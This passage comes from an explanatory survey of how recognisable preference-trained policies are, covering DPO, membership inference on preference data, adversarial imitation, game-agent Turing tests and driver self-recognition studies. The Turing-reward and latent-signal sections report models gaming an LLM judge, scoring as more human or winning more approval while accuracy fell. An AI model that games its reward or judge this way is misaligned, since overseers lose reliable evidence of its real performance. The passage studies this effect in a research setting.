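One of the study's examples suggests what a real improvement would look like. The annotator judged whether "He's a bad lot" implies "He's a dishonest person", and explained, "Bad people can be both honest and dishonest." The fine-tuned model wrote that he could be dishonest but could also be a good person, which misses the annotator's point. The CAPO model wrote that he is a bad lot but could be honest or dishonest, which matches the annotator's reasoning as well as their style. However, the researchers picked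 this example to illustrate CAPO's strengths.

### Models trained on American and British ratings

Training on the preferences of a whole country seems to leave a much weaker trace, if any. The forum post *do llms learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback* describes a small experiment at Stanford. It followed up Anthropic's finding that a model can pick up another model's preference for owls from number sequences that model generated. The researchers wondered whether ratings of everyday conversations could pass on the raters' culture in a similar way.

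They used DPO to train four copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of chatbot replies rated by people in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The ratings came from PRISM, the same collection that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistent ratings. The researchers left out conversations about politics and values.

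The American and British models then answered 30 neutral prompts, and a classifier used 22 features of style to classify each answer as American or British. It was right 52.7% of the time, and its accuracy varied by about 9.6 points across parts of the data. With about 300 answers, guessing would usually score between 44% and 56%, so this result is no evidence that the models differ.

Only three of the 22 individual features had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and about one would do so by chance. The American model used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. The researchers also compared all four models' answers to survey questions with the answers people gave in each country. Every model was closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, and no model reliably matched its own country's opinion better than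 the other models did.

The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the researchers' post under a rule against text that relies heavily on language models, so the rejection doesn't show that the experiment was flawed. The researchers call the work preliminary and warn of random noise. A larger model or more ratings might give a different result.

A likely explanation for the contrast with CAPO is that the annotator models learned from text the annotators had written, so they could copy the annotators' phrases, while the PRISM raters only scored chatbots' replies. People within a country also disagree with each other, which makes it harder to detect what the country's raters have in common. The amount of preference data probably doesn't explain the contrast, since CAPO used fewer pairs.

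Ana's robot is more like the PRISM models in this respect, since it learns from her choices between clips and not from her driving. CAPO's high group confidence is therefore a poor guide to how recognisable her robot would be.

The two classifiers also had different training data. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on the people's own annotations, so a policy could score well only by resembling its annotator. The Stanford researchers trained theirs on the two models' output, so even if it had scored 90%, the reason might have been a chance difference between two training runs. To rule that out, they would have needed to train several models per country and test the classifier on models whose output it had not been trained on.

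### Tracing the training records

A tester who has access to a policy's probabilities can look for traces of the training data directly. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, developed a version for preference records, which consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Their score is

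score = π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)

where π and π_ref are the trained and starting policies' probabilities, as in DPO. Suppose training made the chosen response in one of Ana's records three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The score is 3 − 0.5, or 2.5. For a similar pair that she never judged, the ratios might be 1.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.6. The higher score suggests that the first pair was in the training data.

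They measured success by the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Stack Exchange questions and answers, where the chosen answer is the one with more votes, this probability was between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven models trained with DPO, and between 0.51 and 0.54 for the same models trained by reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. A likely reason is that only DPO trains the policy directly on the records.

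Leaving a strong trace didn't make a policy better at its task. For Mistral-7B, one of the seven, the DPO version's answers had an average reward-model score of −1.04, and the reinforcement learning version's had −0.77, where higher is better. The comparison is probably biased towards reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to score well on a reward model. Still, the reinforcement learning version, which was nearly impossible to trace, was at least not obviously worse.

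The results on film reviews show why. The chosen text was the more positive one, and the larger models learned this rule almost at once. They then favoured positive text as much in new pairs as in the training pairs, and the test results for the two largest DPO models with 7 billion parameters were 0.50 and 0.56. The test would likewise detect no difference between new and training pairs for a policy that follows Ana's preferences equally well everywhere, or for one that had learned nothing from her.

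Later work uses similar tests to check privacy protections. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared 1,000 training records with 1,000 unused ones. Models trained on artificial preference data generated under a formal privacy guarantee scored close to 0.5. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) counts a record as used only if training drew it at least once, since a short run can miss part of a dataset.

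*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a different test, which involves guessing which of two responses a record marks as preferred. The test compares the trained model's guesses with those of a model that never saw the preference labels, because some preferences, such as for a correct answer over a wrong one, are easy to guess without them. Suppose the model without labels guesses 65% of Ana's choices correctly and the policy trained on her choices guesses 90%. The extra 25 points could come from memorising her choices or from learning her taste. Repeating the comparison on choices of hers that were left out of training would help to separate the two, because the policy can't have memorised those.

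Membership inference could also be used to test attribution. None of these studies used one person's preferences, but a tester with Ana's and Ben's records could check which set a policy shows stronger signs of having been trained on. If the policy had memorised Ana's choices, the tester would probably name her correctly, even if the policy went against her wishes in every situation her records don't cover.

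## Imitation learning and game characters trained to be recognised

Chen and colleagues used a classifier to choose among finished copies of a policy. Other researchers use a classifier during training, and its predictions determine how the policy changes. Some train policies to be mistaken for someone else, and one trains game characters to be easy to identify.

### Learning to fool a classifier

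Suppose Ana steers the delivery robot by remote control for an afternoon, and the robot learns from the recordings. This is called imitation learning. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict Ana's action in each recorded situation. Small errors build up, because one wrong turn can take the robot somewhere Ana never drove, where it has no example to follow. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain her driving. This avoids the build-up but is slow, because many versions retrain a policy every time they adjust the reward.

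Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a more direct way. They train a discriminator, a classifier that looks at a situation s and an action a and gives the probability D(s, a) that they came from the robot and not from Ana. The objective is

(average of log D(s, a) over the robot's driving) + (average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over Ana's driving) − λ·H(π)

Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise this and the policy to minimise it. H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are, and λ sets how strongly training encourages randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to 0 for all but one of their tasks.

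Each round of training starts with the robot driving under its current policy. The discriminator is then updated to raise D for the robot's recorded steps and lower it for Ana's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to lower log D, which makes actions that resemble Ana's more likely. A limit on the size of each policy update keeps noisy estimates from changing the policy too much.

Suppose Ana takes the wide path 80% of the time and the robot takes it 50%. The best possible discriminator gives each action a value equal to the robot's share divided by the sum of both shares, which is 0.5/1.3, or 0.38, for the wide path and 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, for the narrow one. Training favours the action with the lower value, so the robot takes the wide path more often. At 80%, both values are 0.5 and training favours neither path. If the robot overshoots to 95%, the values become 0.54 and 0.20,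 and training favours the narrow path. The retrained discriminator therefore corrects exaggeration, unlike the fixed classifier that kept giving higher scores for more exclamation marks.

With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two drivers' behaviour. Like the total variation distance, this is 0 only when the two drivers behave identically. But *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that the method aims to match the expert's behaviour, not to recover the expert's true reward. Once the robot drives exactly like Ana, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so it contains no information about what she wants.

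Ho and Ermon had a better check than the discriminator. Their experts were policies trained on known cost functions in nine simulated control tasks, so Ho and Ermon could score the imitators on the same functions, which had not been used to train the imitators. In the physics simulations, the new method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert at making a simulated humanoid walk, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance on that task. This check isn't available when the expert is a person, because the person's cost function is unknown.

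### What a fooled classifier shows

If the discriminator can't distinguish the robot from Ana, they may drive alike, or the discriminator may be missing a difference between them. A discriminator that receives distances but not speeds can't detect that the robot drives twice as fast as she does. Ho and Ermon make a similar point about older methods, which were limited to rewards built from a fixed list of features. Unless the expert's real reward is one of these, a policy can do as well as the expert on all of them and still behave differently.

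Their own discriminator has a similar limit because it judges one step at a time. Suppose Ana strictly alternates between the wide and narrow paths while the robot picks one at random each time. Both use the wide path half the time, so their single steps look the same, but anyone who watched ten trips in a row would notice the difference.

The choice of classifier can matter a great deal. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) trained a neural network to tell human players from bots in a tactical war game, using both numerical and spatial data. It reached an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier classifier that used only the numerical data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Someone with only the earlier classifier could have concluded that the bots played much like people.

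The game also has to let players behave differently enough to be told apart. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that in rock-paper-scissors even random play is a legitimate strategy, so little distinguishes a person from a bot. They cite a study that found it hard to tell people from bots even in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Another study they cite found that judges assessed bots more accurately when watching from behind the character than from the character's own viewpoint.

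### Where people and classifiers disagree

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) compared human judges with classifiers on the same videos of a commercial 3D game, in which a character had to reach a marked location. Each video showed either a person playing or one of two trained agents. The "symbolic" agent received positions and distances as numbers, and the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image.

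Sixty judges took part, 30 for each agent. Each judge watched six pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was more likely to be human. They were right 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one. The two best classifiers, which received only the character's position, were right 85% of the time on the same pairs. These results suggest that a classifier could replace the judges.

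But each judge also saw four pairs in which both videos showed agents. Judges in one group chose the hybrid agent as more human-like 78% of the time, and judges in the other group did so 62% of the time. The two best classifiers agreed with the majority of judges on only 47.5% and 40% of these pairs, and none of the six classifiers tested did better than 52.5%. There were only eight such pairs, so these figures are rough, but they are no evidence that the classifiers had learned what looks human to people.

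The classifiers had learned to separate people from agents, and they could use any difference between the two, including differences that people don't notice or that don't show which of two agents is closer to human. Similarly, a classifier might perfectly separate Ana's driving from Ben's and still be useless for deciding which of two robots drives more like Ana. Devlin and colleagues also recommend against using their classifiers as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

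Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built an agent for the same game that judges could not tell from a person. They looked at what made the two earlier agents recognisable, then penalised the new one for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving slowly, and let it make finer turns. All three agents reached the goal about equally fast. The median judge was right 83% of the time against each of the earlier agents but only 50% of the time against the new one. Judges explained their choices with reasons such as smooth movement, a sense of purpose and whether the character ran into objects.

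Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% interval for the median judge's accuracy includes 50%. This standard is fairly easy to meet, because each judge saw only six pairs and so the median moves in large steps. Even if judges were right 55% of the time, the median would usually still be three out of six. All 92 judges of the new agent also saw the same six pairs, so the result may depend on which videos were in them.

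On some tasks, judges have few cues for telling agents from humans. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), 19 people compared videos of human demonstrations with videos of trained agents. An agent trained purely on reward almost never passed for human when opening a door, but every agent did best on a task that involved turning a pen in the hand. A follow-up with 22 judges, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), also found the pen task the hardest to judge. The strongest agents came close to 50% on it, and judges often found no reliable cue. An agent's score on that task alone would be weak evidence of how human its behaviour is.

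### Rewarding a model for passing as someone

All these tests ask whether behaviour looks human in general. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a language model to pass for particular people. An LLM judge saw a person's earlier messages and two replies, one by that person and one by the model. It rated which was more likely to be the real one on a scale from 1 (surely the person's) to 7 (surely the model's). The reward was

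reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1)/6

so ratings of 6 and 7 earned no more than a 5. The researchers added this cap because in early experiments the judge came to rate the model's replies as substantially "more human" than the real ones. They took this as a sign that the model was exploiting the judge.

The cap didn't entirely prevent this. When human judges had to choose between the two replies, they picked the model's 57% of the time in chatbot conversations (95% interval 52% to 62%) and 50% of the time on Reddit threads. A perfect copy would score 50%. One possible reason for the chatbot result is that real people are sometimes out of character. In one of the study's examples, the real user abruptly changed the subject, while all the models stuck to it. A judge who has only a person's history to go by will tend to favour the more typical reply. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may learn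 a judge's blind spots instead of becoming more like the person.

A judge's guesses can still be a useful reward if they depend on something worth learning. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a small language model was rewarded when a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, mistook the small model's answers for its own. The small model was never given the correct answers, but its accuracy rose by 5 to 13 percentage points on commonsense questions, school mathematics, programming and database queries. This worked because DeepSeek was more likely to attribute correct answers to itself. When the small model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, the right ones received a higher average reward for 71% to 90% of questions, depending on the subject.

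In a run on school mathematics with GPT-5 Mini as the judge, the share of answers the judge claimed rose from 84.9% to 88.0%, while the small model's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. The small model had started writing its final answers in a format the marking program didn't accept, so its mathematics may not have worsened. But anyone following only the judge's guesses would have thought training was going well.

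### A policy trained to be traceable

Life simulation games such as *The Sims* have many computer-controlled characters. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (Hong, 2026) uses a single policy to control them all. Each character has a persona, a two- or three-sentence description of its occupation and personality, and the policy should make a sociable chef behave differently from a reclusive artist.

These personas are written descriptions, not people's preferences. Hong generated 300 of them by combining 15 personality types with 20 occupations. Nobody compared clips or rated behaviour to produce them, so nobody can say that a character has got their preferences wrong. The policy's task is also easier than that of Ana's robot, because the policy is given a description of what is distinctive about the character, while the robot has to infer what is distinctive about Ana from her choices.

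A language model turns each description into a vector, and a small trained layer reduces it to 64 numbers. The policy receives these numbers and the character's situation. In the main experiment, four characters live on a six-by-six grid and choose among 20 actions, such as eating quickly or resting alone. They earn reward for meeting needs like hunger and sleep, for socialising, and for actions that suit their personality.

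To make behaviour traceable, a second network called the trajectory encoder turns the record of what a character did into another 64 numbers. Training then minimises

loss = −log [ exp(sim(g(τ), e_p)/T) / Σ exp(sim(g(τ), e_p′)/T) ]

where τ is the record, g(τ) is the encoder's vector for it, e_p is the vector of the persona that produced it, and sim measures how similar two vectors are. The sum runs over all the personas in the current batch, p included, and T is 0.07. The fraction is the probability that the system gives to the right persona in a k-way attribution test. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

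Suppose the batch has three personas, the chef, the artist and an accountant, and the record comes from the chef. If the record's similarities to them are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the chef gets a probability of 77% and the loss is 0.26. If the similarity to the chef rises to 0.4, the probability rises to 93% and the loss falls to 0.07. Hong adds half of this loss to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. A smaller third term encourages personas to act differently in the same situation.

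In Ho and Ermon's method, the classifier and the policy are trained against each other. Here, training improves the encoder and the persona vectors together, which can produce a shared set of signals that identify each persona. The loss does not require these signals to suit the persona. For example, a chef who always walks around the table twice before sitting down would be easy to identify, even though the habit has nothing to do with being a chef.

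### What changes without the loss

Hong tested the policy on 60 personas from four occupations that were absent from training, so guessing would identify 1.7% of them.

| Version of the policy | Personas identified | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 17.0% | 104.1 |
| Without the traceability loss | 1.7% | 118.4 |
| Without the term for acting differently | 16.0% | 122.1 |

Without the traceability loss, identification fell to chance while reward went up. Hong concludes that reward can hide the loss of a character's identity. In the last row, removing the other term raised reward even more and barely affected identification, so reward and traceability don't have to conflict. Part of the reward is for actions that suit the personality, and the total doesn't show which part went up, so the less traceable policy could even have been truer to its personas.

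Hong tried the same method in Melting Pot, a set of games about cooperation and conflict. The encoder had to identify which of ten personas from training was playing, so chance was 10%. The table also shows how differently the personas acted in the same situations, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when they act identically.

| Game | Identified, with loss | Identified, without loss | Difference, with loss | Difference, without loss |
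|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting shared apples | 56.4% | 7.1% | 2.11 | 5.82 |
| Cleaning up a shared space | 69.0% | 9.5% | 1.01 | 2.91 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 62.5% | 12.5% | 2.87 | 4.54 |

Without the loss, the personas differed more in behaviour, but the encoder could no longer identify each one. Hong takes this to mean that the loss makes policies traceable, not just diverse.

At least part of this result has a simpler explanation, which is that the traceability loss also trains the encoder. Hong notes, about a larger version of the grid experiment, that without this loss the vectors for behaviour and personas "receive no alignment signal". An encoder that has never learned to match behaviour to personas will score at chance even if the behaviour differs clearly between personas. Personas that act more differently in the same situations should, if anything, be easier for a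 good observer to tell apart. One could test this by training a new classifier on samples of each persona's behaviour, separately for the policies with and without the loss.

Hong also measured, without using the encoder, the rank correlation between how different two personas' vectors are and how differently the two characters act. In an early version of the grid experiment, this correlation was 0.73 with the loss and 0.64 without it, although identification without the loss was at chance. In a larger version, it was 0.73 with the loss and 0.25 without it. When Hong moved the policies into a commercial game engine, it was about 0.25 with the loss and 0.57 without it. So in two of these three comparisons, the policy trained without the loss clearly still responded to its personas.

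Hong kept two of the 12 Melting Pot personas out of training, and the trained encoder never identified either of them correctly in 11 runs with the full method.

### Whether people could read the characters

Hong also ran a pilot with 30 human readers, who all judged the same 30 items. Each item listed a character's actions in plain labels such as "read", "rest" and "eat", and participants chose which of two descriptions had produced the actions. They were right in 612 of 900 judgments (68.0%).

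This is better evidence of recognisability than the encoder's score, because the participants had not learned any signals along with the policy. But it isn't evidence that the loss helped, because nobody judged the behaviour of characters trained without it.

The average also hides large differences between items.

| Share of participants who were right | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 15 |
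| 70–79% | 2 |
| 40–69% | 8 |
| Below 40% | 5 |

Participants did well on half the items, but on five others most of them chose the wrong description. The labels may partly explain these errors, since a list that contains "eat" and "rest" doesn't show where, when or with whom those actions took place.

Hong gives a 95% interval of 64.9% to 71.0%, which would be correct for 900 independent judgments. The judgments weren't independent, because all 30 participants judged the same 30 items. If a chef's actions happen to look like an artist's, most participants will make the same mistake, and after the first few wrong answers, the rest add little information. Judgments by the same participant are also related, because some participants are better at the task than others.

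The table shows how strong the effect is. If every judgment had an independent 68% chance of being right, about three items would reach 80% by luck, and almost certainly none would fall below 40%. In fact, 15 items reached 80% and five fell below 40%. Assuming typical scores of 90%, 75%, 55% and 20% for the four rows gives the right overall average. With those scores, and the 30 items treated as the sample, the interval runs from about 58% to 78%, which is still above chance but three times as wide. Hong kept only the totals for each item, so the differences between participants can't be calculated.

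### Recognisability as a training target

If observers recognise a policy that nobody trained to be recognisable, one possible reason is that it learned its source's preferences. Once training rewards recognisability directly, a much simpler explanation for a high score is that the training worked. The exaggerated annotator models showed a mild form of this. Hong's loss favours whichever habits are easiest to trace, such as the chef's circling of the table. Ana's beep was an accident of her training clips, but this kind of training could produce a similar cue by design.

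For the same reason, a discriminator that Ana's robot has learned to fool can't also test how closely the robot's driving matches hers.

One of Hong's other experiments comes closer to testing fidelity. Hong wrote 50 new personas based on characters from existing games and on original ideas, each with a list of actions that the character ought to prefer. For 22 of them, at least two of the character's three most frequent actions were on the list, which would happen about 9% of the time by chance. Another 21 had one action on the list, and seven had none. A character gets no credit on this test for circling the table. Some of the failures had little to do with learning. For example, none of the 20 available actions allowed a family-oriented caretaker to protect anyone. Hong didn't repeat the test without the traceability loss, so it is unclear whether making the characters easier to trace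 also made them more like their descriptions.

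## Drivers asked to recognise their own style

Ana may not be the ideal observer for her own robot, even though she knows what she wants better than any stranger does. In a discrimination test, she has to recognise how she behaves, and people rarely see their own behaviour from the outside. Researchers have studied this by recording drivers in a simulator and later letting them ride in a car that repeats their driving.

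In these experiments, the car replays the driver's own recording instead of running a trained policy, so the results put a ceiling on how well drivers could recognise a policy trained on their preferences. A driver who can't pick out a recording of their own driving is unlikely to pick out a policy that only resembles it.

### Riding in four cars

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile simulated route. On a later date, the students rode through parts of it as passengers in four automated cars. One car repeated the student's own driving and another repeated a different participant's. The other two followed an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded themselves. Nobody told the students that one of the styles was theirs. On each of four tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car,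 they rated every car for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of the 15 students failed to identify their own style among four cars, so five to eight of them succeeded. Guessing would give just under four correct answers on average. It would give eight or more about 2% of the time, and five or more about 31% of the time. The students probably had some ability to recognise their own style on the task with the best results, but may have had none on the task with the worst.

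Mistaking another driving style for your own is a small error if the two are similar. To allow for this, Basu and colleagues scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as following distance and speed at junctions. The score of the style that students thought was theirs correlated at 0.40 with the score of their actual style. Basu and colleagues call this "little correlation", which slightly understates it. Actual style accounts for about 16% of the variation in perceived style, so the students had some idea of how they drive.

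Drivers' preferences matched their beliefs about their own style much more closely. On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the defensiveness scores of the two styles had a correlation of 0.86.

On average, the students preferred more defensive driving than their own. But the difference was clear on only two of the four tasks, and on one task they preferred, on average, more aggressive driving than their own. One student said their own recording left "a lot of room", probably more than they would have left. Only nine of the 15 students preferred a different style from their own on at least one task, so the other six seem to have put their own style first, or joint first, every time.

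### Hiding what gives the driver away

During pilot sessions, some participants recognised themselves by the effects of faulty equipment rather than by their driving style. The simulator's steering was too sensitive and its brakes weren't sensitive enough, which left jitter in the recordings. One participant said, "This looks like how I was driving," and recalled stopping at the junction after pressing the tight brake too early, an incident the equipment had caused.

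Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the brake and steering. For the second session, they kept the route and traffic conditions but changed the scenery and the look of the other cars. They used only six of the original 14 manoeuvres, combined into the four tasks, and presented them in a new order. They also shuffled the four styles within each task.

Finally, they smoothed the recordings with a bilateral filter, which evens out small fluctuations but largely preserves big changes such as a lane change. They applied it only to sideways movement on the expressway. In the one example the paper shows, the filter reduced the variation in the car's sideways position by 15%.

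Such a filter may remove more than surface markers. A wobble caused by over-sensitive steering isn't something the driver wanted, and it would disappear in a better car. But someone who likes to drift towards the inside of a bend also moves sideways, and a filter can't separate that habit from the wobble. In this study the loss was probably small, because the filter didn't change the distances between cars, which make up much of the defensiveness score. But the researchers didn't compare recognition with and without smoothing, so the smoothing could have caused some of the students' failures.

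Identifying cues are easier to remove in studies of body movement, which show a person as a few moving dots on a dark background, hiding the face and clothes. In *Decoding identity from motion* (2020), the researchers also gave everyone's dots the same body proportions. Limb length identifies people but expresses no preference, so little is lost by removing it. In *The Impact of Autistic Traits on Self-Recognition of Body Movements* (2019), the researchers waited an average of 84 days between recording and testing, so that people would be unlikely to remember the particular movements they had made.

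People do fairly well on these tests. According to *Individual differences and motor planning influence self-recognition of actions* (2024), earlier research found that they recognise their own movements from dots more accurately than those of friends they are used to seeing. The usual explanation is that people can connect what they see with the experience of making the movement. This may help less in a car, where a passenger sees the road and feels the car move but doesn't see the driver's hands and feet.

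### Replays without smoothing

A more recent study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), replayed people's own steering to them exactly as recorded. It used a simulator with a real car cabin on a moving platform. Participants steered along a winding country road, supposedly to get to know the route, while the researchers secretly recorded them. The car controlled its own speed throughout. Participants then rode in four automated styles, in both clear weather and rain. One was the replay, one kept to the centre of the lane "like on rails", one was sporty and cut corners, and one was passive, with gentle cornering and a clear move away from oncoming trucks. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32.

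After each ride, participants labelled it "passive", "like on rails", "similar to mine" or "sportive". They labelled the replay correctly 48.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. In a final survey, 18% said that they had clearly recognised the replay, 59% that they had partly recognised it and 23% that they had seen no similarity.

The 48.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants also chose "similar to mine" for the other cars. Someone who gave that label to half of all rides would be right about half the replays without recognising anything. The labels also overlap, so a gentle driver who accurately calls the replay "passive" is marked wrong.

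Since these replays had no smoothing, the filter is probably not the main reason the students in the earlier study did poorly. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two studies removed different things. Haselberger and colleagues left people's steering untouched but took away their control of speed and braking, and some drivers may know their own speed and braking habits best.

Participants gave their own replay an average of 7.0 out of 10 for satisfaction, compared with 8.3 for the passive style. For comfort, the averages were 7.1 and 8.4. This suggests that people don't particularly want a copy of their own steering. But half of the participants had never driven in a simulator before, and an exact replay includes any clumsiness that resulted. Some may have disliked their simulator driving but been happy with how they normally drive.

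### "Like me" and "I like it"

Suppose Ana rides in several cars, enjoys one of them most and says that it drives like her. She may have enjoyed it because she thought its style was her own, or the enjoyment may have led her to think so, since most people believe they drive sensibly. She may also have based both answers on how well each car fitted her idea of good driving.

The correlation of 0.86 is compatible with all three explanations. The students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so one answer could easily have influenced the other. An experimenter could separate the first explanation from the others by telling randomly chosen riders that a particular car was copying them. If those riders liked the car more than the other riders did, their belief must have affected their preference.

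Other results suggest a weaker link. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a system that learns a driver's style and can make it more aggressive or more cautious. Twenty-four people each rode in four versions and rated them. Perceived similarity correlated at only 0.16 with trust, 0.27 with perceived competence and 0.34 with perceived intelligence. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.86, which concerns only each person's favourite car. Still, they show that people can think a car drives like them without thinking especially highly of it.

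Researchers can also confuse the two judgments. In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained personalised driving models for 50 people and asked 50 participants whether they preferred these models or the general model used as the starting point. On the two test routes, 76% and 72% preferred the personalised version. The researchers take this as a sign that their similarity score matches how people perceive driving style, but people could prefer a model for many reasons besides its similarity to a particular driver.

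Personalisation made the models only slightly more similar to their drivers. On the study's scale, where 1 means identical, it raised the average similarity between model and driver from 0.665 to 0.680. Repeated drives by the same person scored 0.941 and drives by different people scored 0.681, so by this measure the personalised models were, on average, about as close to their own drivers as one driver is to another.

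If Ana partly means "this is good" when she says "this is mine", relying on her answers in a discrimination test is risky. She might claim Ben's robot as her own because it is smoother than hers, and the tester would then record her opinion about quality as a failure to recognise her own style. Her mistakes might still show which robot suits her better, but asking her that directly would be simpler.

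### Driving and being driven

Much of the research on personalised driving still treats a person's own driving as the target. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, says that users would expect an automated car to closely match their own driving habits. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's behaviour is "recognizable as each driver's own style". It bases this on ten evaluators' ratings of how similar the system's driving was to each driver's recordings, and on a classifier that usually placed the system's driving in the right group of drivers. Neither measure shows whether the drivers would want to be driven that way.

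Several studies suggest that many drivers wouldn't want an automated car to drive the way they do. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove a simulator and then adjusted an automated car until they were comfortable with it. The automated cars ended up driving more slowly and smoothly than the people had, staying closer to the centre of the lane and leaving larger gaps. Some of this may be due to the software, which probably steers more steadily than a person whatever the settings. The lower speeds and larger gaps are better evidence of what people wanted.

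Shah and colleagues also report that people's preferences for automated driving were often "inversely related" to their manual driving. That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose Ana drives at 130 km/h and Ben at 120, and they set their automated cars to 110 and 100. Both have gone from above the overall average of 115 to below it. A similarity measure centred on that average would make their preferences look like the opposite of their driving, even though both only asked for 20 km/h less and Ana still wants to go faster than Ben. Shah and colleagues don't say whether they standardised the two conditions together, which would cause this problem.

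People differ in how they want their own driving style changed, so a developer can't satisfy everyone by copying each person's driving and making it a little more cautious. In the study of adjustable styles, more than 25% of participants preferred the cautious version to a copy of their own driving, and more than 20% preferred the aggressive one. More conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version, while self-described fast drivers rated the aggressive one more highly.

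The gap may also depend on trust. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people written scenarios and asked how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. Overall, they wanted the car to go slightly slower. The people with the most trust in automated cars wanted nearly the same speed as their own, so the gap could shrink as people get used to the technology. The study also cites earlier experiments in which people preferred a style like their own. But its participants reported their own speeds, so it compares what they want with how they think they drive. Those two also matched closely in the first simulator study.

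Copying people's actions can also mean copying their mistakes and awkward workarounds, just as a chess model can copy its player's blunders. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver whose car slowed down too early for a new speed limit. The driver pressed the accelerator four separate times. The driver wanted a later, smoother slowdown, and a car that repeated the four bursts of acceleration would not have provided it.

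Their system adjusts such corrections before learning from them. To allow for late reactions, it starts each correction up to three seconds earlier. To allow for overreaction, it sets the new speed halfway between the car's original plan and the adjusted correction. If the car planned to drive at 60 km/h and the driver pushed it to 80, the car will aim for about 70 next time, and the driver can correct it again if that is still too slow.

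In a simulator test with 43 people, average satisfaction rose from 3.69 out of 5 with the ordinary system to 4.27 with one that had learned from the participant's own corrections. The share of driving time with a correction in force fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Nobody tried a system that had learned from someone else's corrections. The ordinary system never exceeded the speed limit, and if most participants found it too slow, another person's corrections might have pleased them almost as much as their own.

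Ana's robot learns from her choices between clips, so it can learn to drive more carefully than she does. Suppose she passes close to pedestrians when she steers by remote control, but prefers clips in which the robot gives them plenty of room. If the robot follows her preferences, observers who have studied her steering may well say that it is Ben's. Her own driving would therefore be the wrong standard for the human ceiling.

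## Experts, friends and strangers judging a model of one person

The drivers knew what they wanted from a car but had rarely seen their own driving from the outside. Friends, colleagues and readers may have observed someone's behavior for years, but they can only infer what that person wants. Several experiments have asked such people to tell the person's replies from those of a language model imitating that person, and one also gave strangers the same replies to judge.

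### Picking out Daniel Dennett

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model several generations behind today's, on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote a great deal about minds and machines. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions with a paragraph each. The model answered each question four times, and participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

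Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022) describes how the researchers chose the machine's answers. They cut each answer at the first full stop that brought it to roughly the length of Dennett's. They threw out about a third of the answers because they were too short or contained the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett", and kept the first four remaining, regardless of quality. They also made all the quotation marks and dashes uniform to remove some obvious surface markers. One reader who took the quiz thought it "cunning" to look for patterns in the dashes.

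| Participants | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| College graduates recruited online | 98 | 24% |

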